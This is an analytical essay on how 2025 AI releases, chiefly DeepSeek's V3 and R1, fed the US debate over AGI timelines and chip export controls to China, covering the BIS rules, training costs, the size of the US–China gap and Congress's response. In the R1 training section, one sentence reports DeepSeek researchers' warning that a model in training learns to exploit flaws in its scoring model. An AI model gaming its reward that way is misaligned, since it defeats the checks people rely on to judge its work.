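# The AI model releases of 2025 in the US debate over AGI timelines and chip exports

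## The dispute over AI chips and AGI timelines at the start of 2025

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of large AI models. A few American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China. In 2025 the argument over those restrictions merged with the question of when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A person's forecast of that date is called their timeline, and it is best stated as probabilities over years.

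In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones in some respects. Models of the same type improved quickly through the spring, and in August OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5 to a mixed reception. Some people took each release as evidence that AI was advancing quickly toward AGI (the fast-progress reading), while others took it as evidence that progress was slowing or that AGI was not near (the plateau reading). People used both readings to argue for chip denial, the policy of keeping advanced chips and the tools to make them out of China, and for export-led diffusion, the policy of selling American chips, models and cloud services widely so that the world builds on them. The releases may therefore have changed few minds and mostly given people new arguments for old positions. Testing this requires knowing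 what the positions were before R1 came out.

### Why AI companies need so many chips

Companies train a language model by running a huge body of text through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and correcting the weights after each batch until the model predicts the text well. Thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. A single answer takes little computing, but millions of people ask at once, and a chip must read the model's weights from its memory again for every few letters of text. For inference, a chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read its memory, therefore often matters more than its arithmetic speed. This is why the best AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers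 build by stacking layers of memory.

The final training run accounts for only part of the demand for chips. In *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), RAND researchers Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim compared model development to chemistry, where a laboratory tries many mixtures before it settles on a formula. A developer's failed experiments use chips too. Inference also contributes to development, because a model's outputs can serve as training data for its successor. Inference became even more important in 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model. Companies use reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts, to train such models to write out long chains of thought before they answer. The longer a reasoning model works on a question, the better it tends to do, and the more chip time it uses.

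Better software, by contrast, reduces the number of chips needed to train a given model. Lin and Heim estimated that over twelve years the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 8,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in two years. Lin and Heim did not think this made chips less important, because the same improvement that lets a company with few chips reproduce last year's model lets a company with hundreds of thousands of chips train a stronger model than any that exists. They are right about relative position, and an embargo can hold Chinese companies behind the advancing frontier, but their estimate also means that it cannot keep any fixed level of capability out of China for long.

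### The export rules from October 2022 to January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first broad rule on chip exports to China on 7 October 2022. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), its officials said China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. They did not mention AGI. The rule restricted advanced chips, their use in supercomputers and the equipment for making them. By default, BIS would refuse equipment licences for Chinese-owned factories working at the 14- or 16-nanometre level or finer.

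Nvidia designed around the chip export limits within months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), they covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then offered Chinese buyers the A800 and H800, with the chip-to-chip link slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. Lin and Heim at RAND judged that the H800 matched the H100's performance, and they wrote that the Commerce Department recognized its mistake within a month but took a year to correct it.

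BIS revised its chip export controls in October 2023. It conceded that the original controls had let China buy chips that trained models almost as well as cutting-edge ones, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The new rule measured a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which is processing performance relative to the chip's area. Without the density test, a buyer could get around the limit by combining many small chips, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explained in *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May*. *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023), from the research firm Rhodium Group, interpreted the rule as a signal to chip designers not to bother developing high-performance products for China, since the rules would catch up with them.

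In November 2023 Nvidia announced three more chips for China, the most important of which was the H20. Nvidia had sharply reduced the H20's computing performance, which RAND put at 6.7 times worse than the H100's, but kept its memory bandwidth high. This made the chip poor for training but good for inference. That compromise seemed tolerable in 2023 but much less so after o1's release, and the H20 was the subject of repeated government decisions during 2025.

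In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. It also added 140 Chinese and China-linked companies to its Entity List, which lists foreign firms that American exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. The press had reported the HBM plan in July, so Chinese buyers had five months to stockpile. The rule also left a gap, because Chinese companies could no longer import HBM on its own but could still import it inside Nvidia's H20 chips.

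On 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office, the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended restrictions on AI chip exports to most of the world. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that one aim was to stop China from getting chips through third countries. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, gave another aim, saying the rule would keep the data centres that train the most advanced models on American soil or that of close allies, while still helping American AI to spread around the world.

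The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes faced a presumption of refusal. Each of the rest, about 120 countries by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, received an allocation of computing power, beyond which BIS would deny licences. Small orders, up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips, needed no licence. Large cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build abroad, with conditions on where their chips went. An American company with 100,000 controlled chips, for example, would have had to keep at least 50,000 in the United States, at least 75,000 in the United States and allied countries combined, and no more than 7,000 in any one country outside that group. The rule also brought the weights of the most powerful closed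 models, initially those trained on 10^26 operations or more, under export control for the first time. It exempted models whose weights anyone can download.

Exporters had 120 days to comply with the AI diffusion rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The deadline fell in mid-May, so the Trump administration had to decide whether to enforce the rule, and it rescinded it that month.

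### What each camp wanted in January 2025

One camp consisted of AI developers who expected AGI within a few years and wanted tighter controls. The most prominent was Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. On 6 January, two weeks before R1, he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) in The Wall Street Journal. They predicted that the leading laboratories would likely have AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027, and they called for strong export controls. At the end of the month, Amodei forecast that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips, as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*. This bar is higher than the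 definition of AGI given above, so his timeline for AGI in that sense was, if anything, shorter. Amodei pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that he had argued for stronger controls some weeks before DeepSeek's success.

Chipmakers wanted market share and opposed the AI Diffusion Rule. In a company statement, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, called the rule "misguided" and said it had been drafted in secret. He argued that it would do nothing for security, since it covered technology already sold in gaming computers, and that America wins by competing and sharing its technology with the world. Dangor (2025) reported in *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker ‘looks forward’ to Trump’s return* that the chipmakers' customers were also unhappy, as were countries left off the list of those allowed unlimited purchases.

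The incoming White House technology advisers sided with the chipmakers later in 2025, but in January they had committed themselves to less. Trump's executive order of 23 January assigned the writing of an AI Action Plan to his science adviser, his AI and crypto czar (the investor David Sacks) and his national security adviser. The goal, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), was to "sustain and enhance America's dominance in AI". Supporters of denying China chips and supporters of selling them could both accept that goal. However, the worry behind the market-share argument was already circulating among Trump's allies. Robert O'Brien, national security adviser at the end of Trump's first term, warned on 7 January in American Global Strategies' *America Cannot Surrender Its AI Dominance* (2025) that China wanted the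 rest of the world to rely on AI technology from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company.

In Congress the China hawks, members of both parties who put denying technology to China ahead of chip sales, thought the existing rules had gaps. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Department in December 2024, and the senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote in early February 2025. The Congressional Research Service cites both letters for the complaint that Changxin, the firm leading China's effort to make its own HBM, was not on the Entity List and could still buy American chipmaking equipment. That complaint did not depend on how soon AGI would arrive. But in November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a "Manhattan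 Project-like program" to reach AGI before China, as GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* records.

These groups overlapped a good deal, and where somebody worked was a poor guide to what they wanted. Amodei wrote his article with a China hawk. The trade group ITI, which warned that further restrictions would disrupt supply chains and drive away partners, counted Google, Microsoft and Amazon among its members, according to heise online's *New export restrictions*. All three develop AI, and Google and Amazon were also investors in Anthropic. Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, said he was "thrilled to empower BIS", which researchers at RAND took as promising for enforcement.

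### Speed, gap and the case for denial

People in all of these groups tended to conflate speed, meaning how fast the world's best models are improving, with the US–China gap, meaning how many months Chinese models trail the best American ones. In *As Trump Reshapes AI Policy*, Egan, Scharre and Chilukuri (2025) moved in consecutive sentences from the prospect of human-level AI within a decade to China's efforts to close the capability gap. Both are fair concerns, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. The table gives an imaginary release for each combination of speed and gap.

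| | The gap changes | The gap stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed departs from the trend** | An American model far exceeds expectations, and no Chinese company matches it within the usual time. | An American model far exceeds expectations, and a Chinese company matches it after the usual delay. |
| **Speed stays on trend** | American models improve as expected, and a Chinese company matches the best of them months sooner than usual. | American models improve as expected, and a Chinese company follows after the usual delay. |

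Amodei saw DeepSeek as news about the gap between American and Chinese AI companies, but not about the speed of AI progress. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, he said that three to five American companies had been able to build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. In *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*, McKay summarised Amodei's view that DeepSeek's savings fitted the established fall in AI costs.

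The unit of measurement can also mislead, because a gap in test points can widen while the delay in months stays the same. Suppose the best American model gains 12 points a year on some test and Chinese models reach each score eight months later. The gap is eight months, or eight points. If progress doubles to 24 points a year and the delay stays at eight months, the gap in points doubles to 16. Speed and gap can influence each other over time, since a close rival may push American companies to hurry. But the news that a Chinese company has caught up is, by itself, little reason to forecast AGI sooner.

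AGI timelines usually matter to chip policy because the benefits and costs of denying chips to China arrive at different times. Denial leaves Chinese companies with fewer chips almost at once. It also sends their money to domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, which may take many years to catch up. If the decisive years for AI come before China can make enough good chips of its own, the United States gets the benefit and the cost comes too late to matter. If those years come in the late 2030s, denial may have helped build the industry that then supplies China. Amodei expected the decisive moment in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China had millions of chips, the result would be a "bipolar world" of two AI powers, as 404 Media quoted him, and that if it did not, the United States and its allies would lead alone, at least for a time. The hawks' argument for keeping chips from the Chinese military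 did not depend on an AGI forecast.

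## DeepSeek R1, January 2025

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released two models within about a month. V3, released in December 2024, is a general-purpose language model. R1, released on 20 January 2025, is a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on the same base. People often confused the two in public discussion. The widely quoted training cost of about $5.6 million was for V3, but R1 caused the alarm in Washington and on the stock market.

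### How DeepSeek trained V3

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word), according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). This design, called a mixture of experts, splits much of the network into small subnetworks and sends each token through a few of them, so a developer can add weights without a proportional increase in the computation per token.

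A language model keeps a record of the text so far and rereads it for each new token. DeepSeek's V3 compresses this record to save memory. DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory than longer ones and which chips can process faster. It scheduled the work so that chips exchanged results while they were still calculating, instead of stopping to wait for each other.

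The main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens. It took just under two months on 2,048 H800 chips, or 2.664 million chip-hours. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to estimate a cost of $5.576 million. At $3 an hour, the same work would have cost $8.4 million.

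DeepSeek stated in the report that this sum excluded its earlier research and trial runs, so it isn't comparable to an American company's whole research budget. The sum presumably also excludes the cost of an early R1-type model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning during the final tuning. The price of renting chips for two months is also a poor guide to the cost of owning them. Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a family that includes the H100, H800 and H20. He put their price at about $1 billion. If the reports were right, V3's final run used about 4% of DeepSeek's Hopper chips.

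### How reinforcement learning produced R1

DeepSeek described R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Nature published a later version in September, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The most striking result in both came from a trial model, R1-Zero. To train it, DeepSeek's researchers gave V3's base model problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic, with no worked solutions to imitate. A program compared each final answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code on test cases, and rewarded success. The model also earned a reward for setting out its reasoning before its answer.

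For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training method scored each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 answers are right and earn 1 point each, while the other 12 earn nothing, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The method then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the right ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A common older method needs a second large network to predict how well a half-finished answer will turn out. DeepSeek did without one, which saved memory and computing.

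R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of either. Its answers also mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read. The researchers therefore trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples before they applied reinforcement learning. They then trained it on about 800,000 further examples, a quarter of which were unrelated to reasoning, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

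The table gives some of the results from *DeepSeek-R1*, as percentages. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet are not reasoning models like o1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it had difficulty using o1 from mainland China.

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
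| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics, came close in science and fell well short on factual knowledge. Neither model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet at software repair.

DeepSeek gave no cost for the R1 stage in January. In the later version it reported 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent, about a twentieth of V3's cost. That again excludes earlier experiments, which DeepSeek ran with a smaller model on A100 chips. Amodei had correctly guessed in January that R1 was "probably very cheap" to make once V3 existed. He said every company was still spending very little on this kind of reinforcement learning, so increasing the amount from $0.1 million to $1 million brought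 huge gains. He thought several companies could make good reasoning models for a short time, but that this would change as spending rose into the hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

The method also needs a reliable way to check answers, a limit that matters for AGI forecasts. For tasks such as writing, a second model has to score the result, and Guo and colleagues warned that a model in training learns to exploit the scoring model's flaws. They had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take a long time to run. R1 was good evidence of rapid progress on problems with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence about other skilled work.

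### Nvidia's fall on 27 January

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index fell by more than 3%, as the Washington think tank Brookings noted two days later in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). Lin and Heim at RAND attributed the fall in technology shares to the apparently low cost of V3 and the low price of R1, which DeepSeek offered at about 4% of the price of o1.

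Selling Nvidia's shares makes sense if cheaper AI means companies will buy fewer chips. President Trump seemed to expect something similar. He called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry but welcomed cheaper models, since "instead of spending billions and billions, you'll spend less", as quoted in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*.

Amodei found the fall "baffling". He argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend as much as before, or more, and get a smarter model for their money. In *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours export controls, similarly argued that if Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times as far on the same fuel, oil reserves would have become more valuable. That would be true only if people responded by driving more than ten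 times as far. Likewise, a fourfold fall in the computing needed for AI raises demand for chips only if companies respond by using AI more than four times as much. Amodei had good evidence that efficiency and spending had risen together in past years, but neither he nor the Foundation showed that demand would always respond so strongly.

The case for chip export controls depends on the same premise. Keeping chips out of China achieves little if companies soon need few chips for the best AI. But if companies will use every chip they can get, the side with more chips keeps its advantage, however efficient both sides become.

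### Was V3 on trend?

In his essay of 29 January, Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by a factor of about 4 each year. At that rate, a developer could expect to match a year-old American model for a quarter of its cost. He also judged V3 to be worse than the American models, by enough that an American developer could have matched its quality for half the training cost. The two reductions multiply to a factor of 8, so V3 would have been exactly on trend if it had cost an eighth as much as the American models of a year before.

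Amodei accepted DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million for training V3 and said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $40 million, V3 was 3.6 to 7.2 times cheaper. That whole range is below 8, and Amodei concluded that V3 was on trend at best, "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve".

The yearly factor of 4 was his guess, but it agrees with other estimates. The eight-month halving that RAND estimated for software is a factor of 2.8 a year. RAND added that better hardware doubles the computing a dollar buys every two years, which is a factor of 1.4 a year. Multiplied together, the two factors give about 4. The hardware trend may not apply here, because V3 ran on a generation of chips that was already on sale before the American models were trained. The Foundation for American Innovation put software progress at the equivalent of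 doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months.

The time interval is a weaker part of the calculation. According to Amodei, Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. The two were therefore 7 to 10 months apart, and he described V3 as close to American models "7-10 months older". But he used a full year to reach 8. The next table shows his calculation with the shorter interval, for each estimate of the trend.

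| Estimate of the trend | Fall in cost per year | Fall in cost over 7–10 months | With Amodei's factor of 2 for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation, slow end | 1.8 times | 1.4–1.6 times | 2.8–3.3 times |
| RAND, software only | 2.8 times | 1.8–2.4 times | 3.7–4.8 times |
| Amodei; RAND, software and hardware | 4 times | 2.2–3.2 times | 4.5–6.3 times |
| Foundation for American Innovation, fast end | 5.3 times | 2.6–4.0 times | 5.3–8.0 times |

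If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million to train, V3's 5.4-fold cost reduction fits Amodei's rate well. The reduction is slightly larger than RAND's software trend predicts and almost twice as large as the slowest estimate predicts.

The factor of 2 for quality is the hardest input to check. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat both American models in mathematics, placed between them in science and trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in software repair. Amodei admitted that a single number does not show such differences, and he thought a factor of 2 was generous to V3. Someone who cared mainly about mathematics would disagree. He also described V3 as an ordinary pretrained model, although DeepSeek had improved its reasoning with outputs from an R1-type model. Without the factor of 2, the expected saving at his rate is only 2.2 to 3.2 times, and V3 cost about half as much as expected. At a rate of 4 times a year,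 that difference is about six months of progress.

Amodei headed a competing company and so had an interest in the answer, and outsiders cannot verify what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost. But his main conclusion still holds. Even with the inputs least favourable to it, V3 was only several times cheaper than the trend predicts, whereas the popular comparison of $6 million with billions implied a factor of hundreds.

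R1 does roughly what o1 does at 4% of the price, a 25-fold drop within four months of o1's first release in preview. Amodei's rate predicts a 1.6-fold drop over that period. But a price includes the seller's profit. Lin and Heim noted that some analysts thought DeepSeek's margins were thin, and that companies such as Google had not yet published prices for their reasoning models. The difference may have had as much to do with OpenAI's lack of competitors as with DeepSeek's engineering.

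### What V3 and R1 implied about AGI timelines

Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's releases did not change his AGI forecast of 2026 or 2027, because it already assumed falling costs. This is consistent, but it also means that the releases did not support the forecast. Someone who expected AGI in 2040 had no reason to switch to 2027 on learning that costs were falling at the usual rate. Yet Amodei's case for urgency depended on the forecast, because he argued that a temporary lead in those years might become permanent once AI systems could help build better ones.

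In the forum discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one commenter found it strange that Amodei had not mentioned R1-Zero, which seemed to be the most important part of DeepSeek's work. R1-Zero had shown that a model could learn to reason well just from whether its answers were right or wrong. To researchers outside the large companies, this suggested that progress in subjects with checkable answers could be faster than they had thought, because it would not have to wait for human experts to write out solutions. It was probably not news to OpenAI, whose o1 model had already reached similar results. If OpenAI had used a similar method, DeepSeek's publication of it helped other companies catch up but did not show that the frontier was moving faster.

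In the same discussion, a commenter objected to Amodei's view that chip controls could leave the United States and its allies as the only owners of such AI. If these models appeared by 2027, the commenter argued, China could steal their weights. The commenter also gave the best answer to this objection, which is that China would probably lack the chips to run the stolen models on a competitive scale. Chip controls would then still matter, though more for inference than for training.

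### Did a shortage of chips make DeepSeek efficient?

On the same day, Brookings reached nearly the opposite policy conclusion from Amodei's. It argued that American companies feel little pressure to use computing power efficiently because they can solve problems by buying more. Export controls denied Chinese engineers that option, so they found more efficient ways to train AI. When China eventually makes its own advanced chips, it will also have the better methods. The controls may therefore be accelerating the progress they were meant to slow, and the United States would do better to invest at home and regulate lightly than to try to hinder its rivals. Brookings made the argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate.

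The argument depends on DeepSeek having been short of chips. Its reported stock makes that doubtful, at least compared with most companies. According to RAND, DeepSeek bought 10,000 A100s before the controls began, for the first cluster of its kind in Asia. Amodei guessed that if it also had 50,000 Hopper chips, its stock was within a factor of two or three of those of the major American AI companies. Lin and Heim also considered the H800s used to train V3 a match for the H100. But the figure of 50,000 is unconfirmed, and with only its A100s and a few thousand H800s, DeepSeek would have had far fewer chips than its American competitors.

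DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation that the company had never lacked money and that its problem was the "bans on shipments of advanced chips". The Foundation took this as proof that the controls were working. But his statement also supports the first step of the Brookings argument, because a company that feels short of chips has a reason to economise. The Foundation partly accepted this, writing that the controls had forced DeepSeek to search for tricks to get the most out of its hardware.

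The evidence is mixed on whether DeepSeek's efficiency methods were a response to export controls. The scheduling of communication between chips looks most like one, since the H800's main handicap was a slower chip-to-chip link. But any developer that trains a large mixture of experts across thousands of chips has to deal with communication delays. The compressed record of earlier text and the mixture-of-experts design save money on every kind of chip, and those were the innovations Amodei singled out for praise. An American company would have had good commercial reasons to develop them even without export controls.

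Lin and Heim gave three replies to the claim that controls backfire:

- American companies constantly improve efficiency too, as their smaller and cheaper models show.
- A shortage of chips limits the experiments through which researchers discover better methods. If scarcity were an advantage on balance, they argued, start-ups with few chips would lead the field.
- The controls had not yet had time to work, since DeepSeek bought its A100s before the restrictions and trained V3 on H800s, which the rules allowed until October 2023.

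The argument about start-ups proves little, because start-ups also lack money, staff and data. The point about experiments is stronger. Brookings showed that scarcity gives engineers a reason to use chips more efficiently, but its conclusion holds only if the gain in efficiency outweighs the loss from experiments they could not run. Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips, though Liang evidently thought it would have done better.

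The point about timing is also sound, but it limits what supporters of controls can claim. If the controls had hardly affected DeepSeek by late 2024, they did not cause its innovations, and Brookings was wrong. But there was then little evidence that they had held Chinese companies back either. The Foundation wrote both that the controls had "not yet had an opportunity to fully bite" and that they had already damaged China's competitiveness. These statements are compatible only if the damage was still small. The Foundation expected it to grow, because a new generation of chips takes two or three years to reach users. The October 2023 threshold would exclude China from each new generation while its existing chips aged.

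Brookings's argument has another problem, regardless of how many chips DeepSeek had. DeepSeek published its methods, and Amodei, RAND and Trump's AI czar, David Sacks, all expected American companies to adopt any they had not already discovered. When everyone shares efficiency gains, AI advances faster everywhere, and the companies with the most chips benefit most. So even if scarcity led DeepSeek to invent new methods, the controls did not necessarily narrow the US–China gap.

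Amodei, RAND and the Foundation all supported controls and wanted to stop sales of the H20, which was legal to export and well suited to running models like R1. RAND and the Foundation also wanted a stronger Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Foundation asked Congress to cover Chinese companies' use of American chips through the cloud. They did not take DeepSeek's use of smuggled chips as a sign that enforcement was hopeless. Amodei reasoned that smugglers may be able to hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion, and that a Chinese AGI project would need chips on the larger scale. His argument is persuasive if AGI requires millions of chips, as he thought, but less reassuring if a company with tens of thousands can stay only a few months behind.

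### How far behind was China?

Sacks gave the best-known estimate of the American lead on 28 January, when he told Fox News that the United States had "somewhere between a three and six month lead" and that Chinese companies were catching up very fast. His evidence was that R1 was comparable to o1, which had come out about four months earlier. A few weeks before, Jake Sullivan had put the lead at 6 to 18 months while defending the AI Diffusion Rule. Amodei compared V3 with American models and found a gap of 7 to 10 months.

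These numbers start from different comparisons, so they don't show that the gap halved in January. Sacks's four months is the time since OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek's own comparison used the December version of o1, which gives a gap of about a month. Amodei compared general-purpose models and counted from when the companies trained them. Release dates also leave out what a company has built but not yet released. Each estimate also depends on which abilities are compared, since R1 equalled o1 in mathematics but scored 17 percentage points lower on obscure facts.

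Sacks also said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning it had trained its own model on their outputs. Fortune (2025) reported that he gave no details, and OpenAI told Fox News only that Chinese companies and others were constantly trying to do this. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek wrote that it had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It conceded that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models and that V3 might have learned from them indirectly.

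Distillation would be a poor explanation for R1's reasoning. OpenAI showed users o1's final answers but not its chains of thought, so there was little to copy, and R1-Zero learned from automatic checks. Distillation could explain part of V3's quality. In that case, imitation would partly account for the size of the gap, and a Chinese company could follow closely for years without being able to take the lead. Sacks expected American companies to make distillation harder and so slow their imitators.

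Sacks and Sullivan both thought the American lead was short. Sullivan saw this as a reason to restrict chip exports. In the interview, Sacks called instead for more data centres in the United States and for American companies to be "scrappy", complaining that they had been complacent. He believed there were "still great advantages to having a lot of chips", so his view of the value of chips was closer to Amodei's than to that of the investors who had sold Nvidia shares.

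Sacks repeated in June 2025 that China was three to six months behind. In January 2026, experts told PolitiFact that China was just months behind in AI, although the United States led in the production of AI chips. This is some evidence against Amodei's prediction that the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models would end quickly. But "months" is too imprecise to confirm Sacks's range or to show whether the gap had changed since R1.

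A proper test of his claim would measure how long it took any Chinese model to match each leading American model across a wide range of tasks. Easier measurements can give a different answer. Comparing the best models with downloadable weights against the best closed ones measures how long a capability takes to become freely available, and not all downloadable models are Chinese. Comparing models on a single subject, such as cyberattacks, measures the delay only in that subject. In January 2025, DeepSeek would have matched OpenAI on a mathematics test, but R1 would have trailed GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released the previous May, on a test of factual knowledge.

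## What Congress did after DeepSeek

China hawks in Congress responded to R1 within nine days. On 29 January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to separate American AI from China's, and the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked the White House to consider controls on the H20. At his confirmation hearing that day, Howard Lutnick told senators that DeepSeek had bought "tons of" Nvidia chips and found a way around the controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025).

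Over the next six months the hawks charged that DeepSeek had smuggled its chips, which would require better enforcement, and that it had bought them legally, which would require stricter rules. They often made both charges at once, but they had much better evidence that the rules were too loose.

### Hawley's bill

The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (Hawley, 2025) proposed to ban trade in AI technology between the United States and China. The bill would bar Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese universities, companies or laboratories, with fines of up to $100 million for an organisation and $1 million for an individual. It would also bar them from investing in or lending to Chinese AI companies that aided the military, helped develop surveillance or were involved in human rights abuses.

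The bill defined "artificial intelligence" broadly enough to include a spreadsheet, since the term covered any automated system that uses computation to "make or aid decisions". Taken literally, the import ban also covered the model weights that DeepSeek had published, and perhaps its methods, so the bill could have denied American developers the main benefit of DeepSeek's work. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) argued more broadly that the bill could stifle innovation and hurt American technical dominance.

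Hawley did not name DeepSeek in the bill and offered little evidence about it. In his press release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), he called R1 a "data-harvesting, low-cost AI model" and argued that China would use any American money and data that reached its AI industry against the United States. No senator cosponsored the bill, and AIP's legislative record, *Decoupling America’s Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act*, lists no action after the bill's introduction.

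### The letters about the H20

The House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, addressed their letter to Michael Waltz, the national security adviser. They asked him to consider controls on the H20 and other chips designed for inference. They also wanted to bar federal agencies from acquiring Chinese AI, with exceptions for intelligence and research, and to require strict licensing for countries such as Singapore unless they cracked down on smuggling.

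The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025) offered uneven evidence. It said that DeepSeek had made extensive use of both the H20 and the H800, but did not distinguish between training models and running them. DeepSeek had reported training V3 and R1 on H800s, and may well have used H20s to run them. The letter also said that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter, but acknowledged Nvidia's disclosure that most of these shipments went to users outside Singapore. That is compatible with smuggling to China, but also with ordinary sales to other countries.

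Hawley joined the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren in a more detailed letter to Lutnick on 3 February. "DeepSeek is an export control failure," wrote Warren and Hawley (2025). They said DeepSeek should not have been able to acquire H800s and blamed a loophole in the 2022 rules, which they accused Nvidia and other chipmakers of lobbying to keep open for more than a year. Their main complaint was therefore against the Commerce Department and the chipmakers. They asked Lutnick to restrict the H20, make exporters check their customers more carefully and strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration instead rescinded in May.

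Warren and Hawley argued that without the delay DeepSeek "would likely not have been able to train R1 as effectively". They were right to be cautious, because DeepSeek already had about 10,000 A100s, nearly five times the number of H800s it used for V3. Those older chips were slower, but DeepSeek could still have trained a large model on them.

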